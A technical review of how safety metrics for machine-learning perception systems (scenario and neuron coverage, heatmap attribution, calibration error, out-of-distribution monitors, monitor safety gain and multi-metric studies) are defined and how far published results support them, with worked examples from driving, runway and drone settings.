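The score depends on the list of conditions that people wrote down. Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, tested a network that marks railway tracks in images taken from trains and trams. The data contained 712 of the 714 possible pairs of labels, a coverage of 99.7%. However, the weather labels were only sunny, rainy and cloudy. When the researchers added artificial fog to the test images, the network's score fell from 57.7% to 43.9%. (The score was mean IoU, the overlap measure used for boxes, applied to the pixels of each class and then averaged.)

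They found a similar gap for stop signs. Their network missed 3.3% of the signs in the original test images and 32.6% after they added artificial snow, a condition missing from the data. Neither result shows how the networks would perform in real fog or snow, but drops this large are a good reason to collect real images.

The railway example supports both critics and defenders of coverage. The score of 99.7% did not reveal that fog was missing, because nobody had put fog on the list. But anyone who knows railways can read "sunny, rainy, cloudy" and notice the omission, which they could not do from an error rate of 3.3%. If the engineers had added fog, the score would have fallen and the tool would have flagged the need for foggy images.

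A single image is enough to fill a pair, as Sahu and Carlan also point out. One image of fog at dusk therefore counts as much as a thousand of clear daylight, even though one image is far too few to estimate an error rate. The metric also doesn't account for how often each condition occurs in use. Engineers can deal with the first problem by requiring a minimum number of images for each pair.

Sahu, Vállez and colleagues (2020), in *Application of the Neural Network Dependability Kit in Real-World Environments*, applied the toolbox to two networks, one that looks for diabetic eye disease and one that detects pedestrians and stopped vehicles in road tunnels. Both teams skipped scenario coverage, because the eye images had too few labels and the tunnel team considered its surroundings constant enough to check the variety by hand.

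### Neurons as lines of code

Testers of conventional software measure how much of the program their tests have run. The simplest measure, statement coverage, is the share of statements that at least one test has executed. It is useful because tests cannot reveal a bug in a line they never run.

This measure is useless for a neural network. The program multiplies and adds in the same way for every image, so a few images run practically all of its code. *DeepXplore* (2017) therefore proposed counting neurons instead:

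neuron coverage = neurons activated by at least one test / all neurons

A neuron counts as activated if its output exceeds a chosen threshold. Suppose a network has four neurons. One image activates the first and second, and another activates the second and third. Together they activate three of the four neurons, so neuron coverage is 3/4, and a tester would look for an image that activates the fourth. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes neuron coverage as a variant of statement coverage.

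Neuron coverage depends heavily on the network and the threshold. In *DeepXplore*, 10,000 images of handwritten digits covered 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons in three networks. But *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs covered nearly all neurons, and reports that unusual errors can still turn up after coverage reaches 100%. *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) measured the neuron coverage of the language model Llama 2 on text classification. With the same texts, coverage was 97% at a threshold of 0.25, 60% at 0.5 and 37% at 0.75. A requirement of "90% neuron coverage" therefore means very little unless it also specifies and justifies the threshold.

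Researchers responded with finer metrics. Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*, review 89 studies of coverage, including these variants:

- *k-multisection neuron coverage* divides the range of outputs that each neuron produced on the training data into k equal sections and counts the sections that the tests reach.
- *Neuron boundary coverage* looks for outputs outside that range. *Strong neuron activation coverage* looks only for outputs above it.
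- *Top-k neuron coverage* counts the neurons that are among the k most active in their layer for at least one test.

The k-activation metric from the 2018 list measures how many of the possible on-off patterns in groups of k neurons the tests exercised. A layer of 256 neurons has 2²⁵⁶ possible patterns, too many to test, but its pairs of neurons have only 130,560 in total. *Importance-Driven Deep Learning System Testing* (Gerasimou, Eniser and colleagues, 2020) instead focuses on the neurons that matter most for the network's decisions.

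Surprise adequacy measures how unusual a test input is for the network by comparing the neuron outputs for that input with those for the training data. A larger distance means more surprise. A good test set should range from familiar inputs to very surprising ones, so surprise coverage divides the scale into equal buckets and measures the share that contain at least one test. For example, if the scale runs from 0 to 10 in ten buckets, tests with values of 0.5, 3.2 and 3.7 fill two buckets and give a coverage of 20%. Surprise has no natural maximum, so the tester must choose where the scale ends, which affects the score.

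All of these metrics rely on a weak analogy with code. A statement in a program has a specific function, so running a faulty one may expose the mistake. A neuron rarely has a function of its own, and Cheng and colleagues (2018) point out that a single neuron's activation usually has little connection with the network's final result. Experiments are therefore needed to show whether neuron coverage helps to find errors.

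### Early experiments on finding errors

In the first results, programs that searched for inputs with high coverage found many errors. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argued that these errors probably came from the programs' search for image alterations that fool the network, and had little to do with coverage. Such harmful alterations exist almost everywhere in the space that the metrics divide up.

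Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is neuron coverage a meaningful measure for testing deep neural networks?*, tested whether neuron coverage measures test quality. To raise coverage, they modified two well-known attack programs by adding a term that favors inputs that activate more neurons. In most experiments, the test sets with higher coverage exposed fewer errors, contained less natural-looking images and produced a narrower spread of predicted classes. If coverage measured test quality, all three should have improved.

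*Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality* (Yan, Tao and colleagues, 2020) compared coverage-guided attacks with attacks that follow the network's gradient and found the coverage-guided attacks less effective. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) took this result as its starting point. According to Guo and colleagues' review, the number of new papers on coverage dipped in 2021 as doubts grew, then recovered as researchers tried new designs.

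### A coverage score that can fall

One of the new designs was Neural Coverage (NLC), from 2023. It has no threshold. For a single neuron, NLC is the variance of the outputs across all tests. For a layer of m neurons, it also includes the covariance of every pair, which measures how far two neurons' outputs vary together:

NLC of a layer = (1/m²) · Σ |cov(i, j)|

The sum runs over all pairs of neurons i and j, including each neuron with itself, and NLC then adds up the layer values. In its original evaluation, NLC did better than all the older metrics.

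Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) argue in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* that NLC isn't really a coverage metric. Suppose two tests give a neuron outputs of +10 and −10, so the variance is 100. Adding two tests with outputs of +5 and −5 reduces the variance to (100 + 100 + 25 + 25)/4, or 62.5. The larger test set therefore scores lower, even though it includes every test in the smaller one. Statement coverage cannot fall when tests are added, because the statements run by earlier tests still count as covered.

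The designers of NLC had suggested fixing this by ignoring any test that would lower the score, but then the result depends on the order of the tests. If +10 and −10 come first, the program ignores the other two and the score is 100. If +5 and −5 come first, the score starts at 25 and rises to 62.5 when the others arrive. Kim and colleagues shuffled real test sets 20 times for each of three networks on two image collections. The gap between the highest and lowest scores ranged from 0.84% to 10.42% of the highest, so an engineer could raise a score by several per cent by reordering the files.

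NLC also has no maximum, so testers cannot use it to decide when to stop. It adds up values from every layer, but the last layer contributed more than 89% of the total in all the networks tested.

The critique also concerns how researchers evaluate such metrics. NLC's designers assumed that test sets which cause a network to make errors more often should have higher coverage. Kim and colleagues reply that a set of only rare, difficult cases may find many errors while leaving most ordinary behaviour untested. They prefer to check metrics against known faults. In a small experiment of this kind, they made 101 faulty versions of a network by planting typical programming and training mistakes. The ordinary test images exposed 44 of them, and a set of slightly altered images exposed 46. NLC's designers would have ranked the altered set lower because the alterations did not change the network's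 answers. A difference of two is too small to show that the altered images are better, but it gives no support to the assumption that they are worse.

### Errors and noise in language models

A coverage metric that rises when testers add erroneous inputs may rise for new inputs of any kind. Ren and colleagues separated the two effects for language models with up to 7 billion parameters. They took 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly and made two altered sets of the same size. In the "noise" set, small changes left the model's answer intact, such as "How" becoming "Htow". In the "error" set, similar changes made the answer wrong, such as "medicine" becoming "medicwne". They then measured how much each set increased coverage over the original texts alone.

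The error set added only 0.32% more coverage than the noise set (0.28% in one passage of the paper), averaged over seven metrics with various settings. For example, in models built like Llama, noise raised neuron boundary coverage by 0.216 and errors raised it by 0.221. The extra increase was statistically significant in 16 of 33 comparisons, so errors probably have a slight effect on coverage, but it is far too small to indicate that a test set will find errors.

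Coverage did better as a measure of variety. Ren and colleagues compared the original texts with two sets made by repeatedly altering a small sample of them, one equal in size to the original and one larger. They expected the original texts to score highest and the smaller altered set lowest. This held in 26 of 33 cases for classification and in 44 of 55 cases once they included translation and summarization. (The paper gives the total as 56, but its tables contain 55.) Coverage also rose as expected in 30 of 33 cases when they enlarged a test set and then added a second class of text.

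This evidence depends on the assumption that altered copies of a few texts are less varied than the originals. Kim and colleagues dispute the same assumption for images. They measured variety by the pattern of neuron outputs and found that altered copies of 100 randomly chosen images kept most of the variety of the full test set, while copies of 100 similar images did not. The result for classes of text is more convincing, since a test set with two classes clearly includes something a set with one class lacks.

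The final experiment used coverage to guide the search for errors. A program altered texts at random and kept those that raised coverage, so that it could alter them again. The table shows how many of 10,000 generated texts fooled a classifier.

| Guidance | Texts that fooled the classifier | Gain over random changes |
|---|---|---|
| None (random changes) | 1,589 | – |
| Neuron coverage | 1,604 | 0.15 percentage points |
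| Strong neuron activation coverage | 1,801 | 2.12 points |
| Neuron boundary coverage | 1,815 | 2.26 points |
| All three | 2,045 | 4.56 points |

The paper's abstract gives the gain as 4.56%, which matches these counts. Its introduction gives 3.35%, a figure that appears nowhere in the results.

The gain from neuron coverage alone is 15 texts, which could easily be chance. With all three metrics, the program found 29% more errors than random changes did, a difference too large to dismiss. However, the guided program built on texts it had already altered, while the random one started from the originals, so some of the extra errors may come from texts that had changed more. A stronger comparison would let both programs make the same number of successive changes and include an attack that follows the gradient.

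### What coverage is good for

These experiments don't count against scenario coverage, which is calculated without using the network's internals. Scenario coverage is useful for planning and checking data collection. In the toolbox's outline of a safety argument, it supports the sub-claim that the data include all operating scenarios, while other metrics support the sub-claims about the network's performance. A high score is reasonable evidence for the first sub-claim if experts have reviewed the list of conditions and each combination has enough images.

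The case for neuron coverage is weaker because a low score may mean either that the tests lack variety or that the network has more neurons than it needs. In the eye-disease project, Sahu and colleagues interpreted the score the second way and removed 74% of the network. Accuracy hardly changed, and the smaller network needed less than half the time per image. This made the network more efficient but did not show that the tests were thorough.

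Trying to fill the gaps in neuron coverage can also produce meaningless images. Sahu and Carlan generated synthetic stop signs until every on-off pattern for pairs of neurons in the chosen layer had appeared. The network missed 98.3% of these signs. Sahu and Carlan present this result as an indication that the metric can uncover critical cases, but they do not show that a camera could record such images, so the figure is not yet evidence of danger on the road.

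Neuron metrics may still help a team choose which inputs to label. If the team can label only 1,000 of 100,000 recorded frames, picking frames that activate the network in different ways may give a more varied sample than picking at random. Ren and colleagues suggest this use for texts but did not test whether the chosen texts led to better models.

### Where the network looks

Coverage cannot show whether a network relies on the wrong features to get the right answer. For example, a detector may recognize pedestrians by the zebra crossing under their feet and do well on every test image that contains a crossing. Cheng and colleagues' two attribution metrics, interpretation precision and occlusion sensitivity, are meant to detect this.

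Both use a heatmap, which engineers make in three steps:

1. Run the network on an image and record its confidence that the object is a pedestrian.
2. Cover a small patch of the image, run the network again and record the new confidence. Repeat this for every position of the patch.
3. Mark a position as "hot" if the confidence falls below a chosen threshold.

In the paper's example, a pedestrian takes up 30 positions on the heatmap. Nine positions are hot, and five of these are on the pedestrian:

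interpretation precision = hot positions on the pedestrian / all hot positions = 5/9

occlusion sensitivity = hot positions on the pedestrian / all positions on the pedestrian = 5/30

The first value should be high, but it is 0.56 because four of the nine hot positions are in the background. The network might therefore miss the same person in different surroundings. The second value should be low, since it measures how much of the pedestrian is critical. It is 0.17, or about a sixth, but all five hot positions on the pedestrian are on the head, so a road sign in front of the head could hide the whole person from the network. Cheng and colleagues recommend adding training images with other backgrounds in the first case and with partly hidden pedestrians in the second.

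Neither metric is safe to use alone. The detector that relies on zebra crossings would have an occlusion sensitivity of 0, the best possible value, because covering any part of the pedestrian does not affect the detection. Its interpretation precision would also be 0, but this is the worst possible value for that metric and so reveals the problem. If no small patch lowers a detector's confidence below the threshold, there are no hot positions, and interpretation precision is 0/0, which is undefined. Both metrics also need labels that outline the exact shape of each object, which cost more to produce than boxes.

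### Whether heatmaps can be trusted

A heatmap is faithful if it marks what the network used. A hot position on an occlusion heatmap is direct evidence that the network's confidence fell when the patch covered that position. The cause of the fall is less certain, because a grey square in the middle of a street is unfamiliar, and the network may be reacting to the square itself instead of the missing part of the image.

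A cold position on the heatmap is weaker evidence, because the network may still use that part of the image. Suppose a detector can recognize a pedestrian from either the head or the legs. Covering either one alone changes nothing, so the heatmap marks neither. Yet the detector fails if a parked car hides the legs and an umbrella hides the head. Covering two areas at once would reveal this, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Cheng and colleagues proposed the metrics without testing how faithful the heatmaps are.

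Other heatmaps use the network's gradient, which takes far less computing than testing hundreds of patches. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested several of these methods by replacing a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer. This destroys what the network has learned, so a faithful heatmap should change a great deal. Some methods passed, including the plain gradient. Guided backpropagation, known for its sharp pictures, produced a heatmap that hardly changed when the researchers randomized the upper layers. The heatmap mostly traced the edges in the image. Since a pedestrian has clear edges, such a heatmap can look convincing whatever the network has learned.

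A high interpretation precision computed from such a heatmap would be worthless evidence. Engineers who want to use the metric in a safety argument can run the same check on their own detector with little effort. They can also test the conclusion directly by pasting the pedestrian onto other backgrounds and counting how often the network still finds the person.

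## Confidence and runtime monitors: does the network know when it may be wrong?

No test collection contains every condition a car will meet, so engineers also want a warning when the network may be wrong during driving. The warning can come from the confidence score that the network gives with each answer, or from a runtime monitor, a component that checks the network in use and flags answers the car should not trust. Engineers have metrics for both, but good values do not guarantee that the warnings will identify errors. Confidence scores can match the network's accuracy on average without being lower for wrong answers, and most monitor benchmarks measure whether a monitor detects unfamiliar inputs, which the network may handle correctly.

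### Expected calibration error

A network is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 90% of the boxes with a score of 0.9 are correct. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gaps:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of predictions in bin b, and N is the total. Suppose a network makes 100 predictions at confidence 0.9, of which 80 are right, and 100 at 0.6, of which 60 are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.1 and 0, and each bin holds half the predictions, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.05.

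If all 100 predictions at 0.9 had been right, the ECE would also be 0.05, because the formula ignores the direction of the gap. The direction matters because overconfidence leads the car to trust wrong answers, while underconfidence can make a detector discard correct boxes that score below its cut-off. If the cut-off is 0.7 and pedestrian boxes scored 0.6 are right 90% of the time, the car ignores 90 real pedestrians in every 100 such boxes. A safety argument should therefore include the gap for each range of confidence, with its sign.

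A network's confidence may be useless for raising alarms even if its expected calibration error (ECE) is perfect. For example, a network that is right 80% of the time and gives every answer a confidence of 0.8 has an ECE of 0, but no confidence threshold can separate its right answers from its wrong ones. An object detector also gives no confidence score to a pedestrian it misses, so the ECE leaves out the most dangerous errors.

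### Uncertainty estimates and their cost

Aravantinos and Schlicht, in *Making the Relationship between Uncertainty Estimation and Safety Less Uncertain*, trace overconfidence to the training labels, which put all the probability on one class and so push the network towards extreme scores. The cheapest correction is temperature scaling. The network's last step turns raw scores a into probabilities, and temperature scaling first divides each raw score by a constant T:

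p_c = exp(a_c / T) / Σ exp(a_j / T)

With raw scores of 4 for "pedestrian" and 1 for "background", the confidence in "pedestrian" is 0.95 at T = 1 and 0.82 at T = 2. Engineers choose T on labelled data before release. The highest score stays the highest, so the answers don't change. The extra computation is negligible. But the same T applies to every input, and a strange object with a very high raw score will still get high confidence.

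Dropout sampling takes more computation. It runs the network several times on the same image, randomly switching off some connections each time, and measures how much the answers vary. At 30 frames a second, 20 runs per frame means 600 runs a second. An ensemble consists of several separately trained networks. If three of them give a pedestrian 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, the average is 0.7, and the disagreement is a sign that the result may be wrong. At the same frame rate, an ensemble of five networks needs 150 runs a second and memory for five sets of weights. Extra hardware can do the runs in parallel, but a car has limited room for it. Aravantinos and Schlicht mention a method that avoids the repeated dropout runs by calculating how the dropout noise would spread through the network.

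### Metrics for unfamiliar inputs

Many monitors are out-of-distribution detectors, which give each input an anomaly score that should be higher for inputs unlike the training data. The simplest score is 1 minus the network's highest class probability. Others measure how far the network's internal outputs are from those for the training data, often using the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for the spread of the data.

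The usual metric is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen familiar one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. If two unfamiliar inputs score 0.9 and 0.6 and three familiar ones score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2, the unfamiliar input scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83.

A monitor in use has one threshold, so researchers also report FPR95, the false positive rate at 95% detection. They define it in two ways, and published figures are comparable only if they use the same definition. *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* (Henriksson, Berger and colleagues, 2022) defines it as the share of familiar inputs that the monitor flags when it catches 95% of the unfamiliar ones. *Vision Also You Need* (2026) defines it as the share of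 unfamiliar inputs that the monitor accepts when it accepts 95% of the familiar ones.

Neither metric accounts for how rare unfamiliar inputs are. Suppose one input in 1,000 is unfamiliar, and a monitor catches 95% of these and falsely flags 5% of the rest. In a million inputs, it would correctly flag 950 of the 1,000 unfamiliar ones and falsely flag 49,950 of the 999,000 familiar ones. Only about 2% of its 50,900 alarms would be correct. At 30 frames a second, it would raise about three false alarms every two seconds. For half of its alarms to be correct, its false alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.1%.

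On a test set with equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar inputs, 95% of the same monitor's alarms would be right. *Towards Structured Evaluation of Deep Neural Network Supervisors* (Henriksson, Berger and colleagues, 2019) includes the precision-recall curve among its proposed measures because it is more informative when one group is rare. The curve helps only if the test set has a realistic mix of familiar and unfamiliar inputs or engineers correct for the difference.

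### Benchmark results from 2025 and 2026

The monitor in that example has an FPR95 of 5% under either definition. Current detectors rarely do as well. The table shows results from *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) for one network trained on ImageNet and one detector, which uses the network's largest raw score. Only the set of unfamiliar images changes. "Near" sets resemble the training classes, and "far" sets are supposed to be clearly different.

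| Unfamiliar images | Type | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-hard | Near | 0.84 | 53% |
| NINCO | Near | 0.89 | 35% |
| Textures | Far | 0.86 | 41% |
| OpenImage-O | Far | 0.95 | 18% |
| iNaturalist | Far | 0.98 | 6% |

An FPR95 of 53% means the monitor either rejects about half of ordinary images or accepts about half of unfamiliar ones, depending on how FPR95 is defined. A developer who tested only on iNaturalist would not notice this weakness. The labels "near" and "far" are also a poor guide to difficulty. For a CIFAR-100 network in *AOE* (2026), the simple detector based on the highest probability has an AUROC of 0.80 on near images and only 0.78 on far ones.

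Newer methods help only a little. *GAFD-CC* (2025) reports an average AUROC of 0.899 and FPR95 of 39.7% over six ImageNet test sets, compared with 0.892 and 40.7% for the next-best method. Larger networks do not solve the problem. The best of 21 detectors had an FPR95 of 72.5% on the new benchmark in *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026), even with a network of 7 billion parameters.

Some of the apparent errors come from the test sets. When *Fi-ImageNet-1k* cleaned 11 older collections of unfamiliar images, the average FPR95 fell from 22.6% to 12.2%. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) found a copy of an ImageNet validation image among images supposedly far from the training data. It also compared detectors across 17 domains and found that their ranking changed from one domain to another. Mahalanobis distance had the best average but did very badly on ImageNet. Results can be worse outside image recognition.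 *MOOD* (2026) tested detectors in 264 settings on networks that predict the properties of materials, and every unsupervised detector had a median AUROC within 0.01 of chance.

The best monitor can also differ from one network to another. Henriksson and colleagues (2022) tested three monitors on four image classifiers. One monitor, ODIN, separated pure random noise from real images almost perfectly on one network, with an AUROC of 0.998. On another network its AUROC was 0.055, so it rated the real image as stranger in about 94% of pairs of a real image and a noise image. A monitor's score is therefore evidence only for the network on which it was measured. The ranking of monitors can depend on the metric too. On one network tested with unfamiliar natural images, ODIN had the highest AUROC, but the simple detector had a lower FPR95.

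### Judging a monitor by the errors it catches

One explanation for these results is that the detectors measure something other than unfamiliarity. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then tested it on dogs. Its training had not required features that distinguish dogs from cats, so it represented the two similarly, and a detector based on Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of only 0.537. Detectors based on confidence instead measure uncertainty about which known label fits, which can be high for a blurred image of a cat, although cats are familiar, and low for an unfamiliar object.

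Safety engineers need a warning that the network's answer may be wrong. Uncertainty about the label comes closer to this than novelty does, although it is a poor measure of novelty. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue that researchers should judge monitors by the network errors they catch. They point out that "unfamiliar" has no clear boundary, whereas anyone with labelled data can check whether an answer was wrong.

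Their brightness test shows the difference between detecting unfamiliar inputs and detecting errors. A network was right on 93.7% of the original images and 80.4% of moderately brightened ones. Suppose a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs examines 1,000 images of each kind and rejects only the brightened ones. It catches the network's 196 errors on those images but also discards 804 correct answers, and it lets through all 63 errors on the original images. Its AUROC for unfamiliar inputs is 1, yet it misses about a quarter of the errors, and about four out of five of its alarms are unnecessary.

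Guérin and colleagues simulated such a perfect detector on 27 sets of unfamiliar images with two networks. Even when the images showed new classes, which the networks could not classify correctly, the detector missed more than 7% of all errors in most cases. It did worse on altered images. The monitor that caught the most errors was also not the one that caught the most unfamiliar inputs. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a later study of how to set monitor thresholds, adopts the same criterion.

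The argument is convincing, but a monitor scored on the network's errors still needs to be tested on unfamiliar data. It can score well on errors in ordinary images and still miss an error caused by an unfamiliar object, such as an electric scooter. Guérin and colleagues therefore recommend including unfamiliar images in the test and scoring the monitor on the errors they cause.

### Three monitors for a runway detector

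In *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022), Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues propose three metrics for this purpose. In the simplest version, each is a share of all test images:

- *Safety gain* is the share on which the network is wrong and the monitor rejects the answer.
- *Residual hazard* is the share on which the network is wrong and the monitor accepts the answer.
- *Availability cost* is the share on which the network is right but the monitor rejects the answer.

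*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) used these metrics for a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The first of three monitors checks whether the aircraft's position and angles are within the operating domain. The second flags images with unusual brightness, saturation, detail or edges. The third stores the ranges of the network's internal outputs for correct detections and flags values outside them. The test used 2,212 synthetic images.

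For comparison, the last column gives the safety gain expected from rejecting the same number of images at random.

| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Gain from random rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Operating domain | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 4.1% |
| Image appearance | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 3.9% |
| Internal outputs | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 2.1% |
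| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 8.2% |

Together, the monitors halve the share of images with an uncaught error, but mostly because they reject 41% of all images. Among the images they accept, the network is still wrong on 17.7%, compared with 20.2% without monitors. The first two monitors do only slightly better than random rejection, and the difference could be chance. The third, which checks the network itself for signs of error, catches nearly twice as many errors as random rejection would. Dario and colleagues conclude that the loss of availability is still too high for safety-critical use.

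The ranking changes on corrupted images. Under the strongest artificial noise, the network was wrong on 81.6% of images. The appearance monitor rejected every image, which is reasonable when so few answers are right. The internal monitor caught errors on only 4.7% of images, because noise also distorts the internal outputs it relies on. In the heaviest fog, the network was still right on 71% of images, but the appearance monitor rejected 95% of all images. Each monitor is useful, but its performance in one of these conditions would not predict its performance in the other.

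A monitor with its own source of information might be less vulnerable to such shared disturbances. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026) trains a monitor to predict directly whether a detector has missed a person, using additional information from a separate general-purpose vision model.

### Setting the threshold

Any monitor with an adjustable threshold can catch more errors by rejecting more answers, so engineers have to decide how much rejection is acceptable. In *Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets* (2024), Henriksson, Berger and colleagues assume a requirement for a network that labels every pixel of a street image. After a monitor has removed doubtful pixels, at least half of the pixels must remain, and the risk, measured as 1 minus the IoU, must be at most 15%.

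The researchers tested three existing networks trained on images of German city streets. On new images from the same collection, the network that generalized best met the risk limit while keeping 98.7% of the pixels. It kept 93.5% on KITTI, 42.7% on recordings by Audi and 0.6% on American street images from BDD100K. The networks therefore failed the requirement on the last two collections, although differences in cameras and labelling rules explain part of the drop. The results are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers varied the threshold for each image, which a car could not do. For one network, rejecting more pixels sometimes raised the risk, because the monitor removed correctly classified pixels first.

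A single threshold also applies the same limit in all conditions. Suppose detections with a certain dropout uncertainty are right 98% of the time in daylight and 85% in fog. A threshold that suits daylight would then be too lenient in fog. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) therefore combines uncertainty with a risk analysis and the operating domain. In its example of a self-parking car, a fault tree traces the hazard of hitting a pedestrian back to measurable conditions such as rain, fog, light and speed, and ranges are set for each. A Bayesian network, a diagram of linked probabilities, combines these conditions with dropout uncertainty and the scenario coverage of the training data. When the car's sensors detect rain, the program recalculates the probability that the detector is working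 safely.

This gives engineers a better basis for a threshold than uncertainty alone, but they still have to choose the probability at which the car should stop. The initial probabilities come from experts, so the result needs checking against real errors. The limits of the operating domain also need checking, because Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance refine them with rules learned from simulations, and two of the printed rules contradict each other. For a car at 60 km/h in rain of 1 cm per hour, with the same light, fog and sun angle, one rule puts the car inside the domain and the other puts it outside.

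### What happens after the alarm

Aravantinos and Schlicht stress that detecting a fault is only half of a safety mechanism, and that the reaction has to be designed separately, for the whole system. Henriksson and colleagues note that rejecting a prediction does not remove the risk, and suggest that the car should proceed with caution. The cautious reaction depends on the situation. A pilot who gets a warning about the runway detector can break off the landing, but a driverless car that stops on a foggy motorway may be hit from behind.

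The reaction also has to be fast enough. Suppose a car travels at 14 m/s, and its monitor waits for six flagged frames in a row to avoid false alarms. At 30 frames a second, this takes 0.2 seconds, in which the car covers 2.8 metres. Braking at 6 m/s² takes another 16.3 metres. If an object first comes into view 15 metres ahead, the car will hit it even though the alarm was correct. Dropout sampling or an ensemble may add more delay.

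*Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024), a survey, describes testing the whole reaction by running the same simulated scenarios with and without the monitor. Guerin and colleagues did this for an emergency brake in 53 simulations with disturbed camera images. The monitor looked good when measured by image, catching about three quarters of the detector's errors and wrongly rejecting only 6.5% of images. But it prevented only about four of the eight accidents and reduced the car's driving time by 80%. Each simulated drive ended when the car braked, so one early false alarm cut off the rest of the drive. The simulation also assumed that the car could stop instantly, so a real car would probably have avoided fewer accidents.

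For some systems, a false alarm is dangerous. Guerin and colleagues also tested a monitor for a drone that has to make an emergency landing in a city. The monitor rejects landing zones that seem to contain roads or buildings. If it rejects every zone, the drone stops its motors and comes down by parachute wherever it is, which may be over a road. In some of the test images, the monitor made the landing less safe by rejecting a good zone.

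## Do the metrics agree? Studies that measure many at once

The ranking of monitors can change with the metric, and so can the ranking of the networks they monitor. Studies that score many networks on many safety metrics find that most scores rise together, but some important ones do not, and a change in training can improve one score while severely worsening another. A few measurements would be enough for a safety argument if all the metrics agreed, but because some conflict, engineers who improve one score have to check whether others have got worse.

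### Nine scores for 326 networks

In *Beyond Accuracy*, one of the largest of these studies, Robin Hesse, Doğukan Bağcı and colleagues tested 326 existing image classifiers on ImageNet and scored each on nine dimensions.

| Dimension | How the study scores it |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of ordinary images classified correctly |
| Adversarial robustness | Accuracy under two gradient attacks with a limit of 8/255, divided by ordinary accuracy |
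| Corruption robustness | Accuracy on ImageNet-C, divided by ordinary accuracy |
| Out-of-domain robustness | Accuracy on sketches, silhouettes and similar images, divided by ordinary accuracy |
| Calibration error | Expected calibration error, combined with a variant that adapts its bins to the data |
| Class balance | 1 minus the standard deviation of accuracy across classes, combined with the same figure for confidence |
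| Object focus | 1 minus the accuracy lost when objects appear in front of the wrong background |
| Shape bias | Share of answers that follow shape instead of texture, for images such as a cat with an elephant's skin |
| Size | Number of parameters |

The object focus score compares a network's accuracy on two sets of edited photographs. Each object appears in front of a background from its own class in one set and from a random class in the other. Both sets contain the same editing flaws, so the difference in accuracy comes from the network's reliance on the background.

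Dividing by ordinary accuracy separates robustness from accuracy, but it makes the scores easy to misread. A network with 80% accuracy and a corruption robustness of 0.5 is right on only 40% of corrupted images. CLIP-L/14, a network trained on pictures and their captions, has an out-of-domain robustness of 1.04 because it does slightly better on the unusual images than on ordinary photographs, where its accuracy is only 76%.

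Hesse and colleagues call all these scores proxies and warn that other tests of the same properties might lead to different conclusions. None of the nine reflects how dangerous an error is.

### When one score rises and another falls

To isolate the effect of a training method, the researchers compared networks trained with it to similar networks trained the ordinary way. In the table, the number before each arrow is the average for ordinary training.

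| Score | Adversarial training (11 networks) | Long training recipe (19 networks) | Self-supervised start (25 networks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.82 → 0.74 | 0.79 → 0.80 | 0.81 → 0.84 |
| Adversarial robustness | 0.12 → 0.52 | 0.12 → 0.47 | 0.16 → 0.24 |
| Corruption robustness | 0.66 → 0.62 | 0.50 → 0.06 | 0.67 → 0.73 |
| Out-of-domain robustness | 0.60 → 0.63 | 0.52 → 0.31 | 0.58 → 0.73 |
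| Calibration error (lower is better) | 0.0056 → 0.0068 | 0.0044 → 0.0030 | 0.0034 → 0.0045 |
| Class balance | 0.80 → 0.78 | 0.78 → 0.75 | 0.79 → 0.81 |
| Object focus | 0.94 → 0.93 | 0.92 → 0.92 | 0.93 → 0.95 |
| Shape bias | 0.29 → 0.72 | 0.25 → 0.27 | 0.38 → 0.39 |

Adversarial training raises the share of attacked images that the networks classify correctly from about 10% to 38%, but lowers accuracy on ordinary images by 8 percentage points. The shares for attacked images are the robustness scores multiplied by accuracy. If all errors were equally harmful, adversarial training would reduce the total number of errors only if attackers had altered more than about one image in five. A car will rarely encounter attacks that often, so the case for this training depends on attacks causing much more harmful errors than ordinary misses.

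The long recipe runs through the training images 600 times and adds several refinements. It barely changes accuracy, but the networks are right on only about 5% of corrupted images, compared with about 40% after ordinary training. Hesse and colleagues suggest that the recipe fits networks too closely to the training data. The length of training is probably not the cause, since a version with only 100 passes had a corruption robustness of 0.04. The drop is large enough that it should be checked independently.

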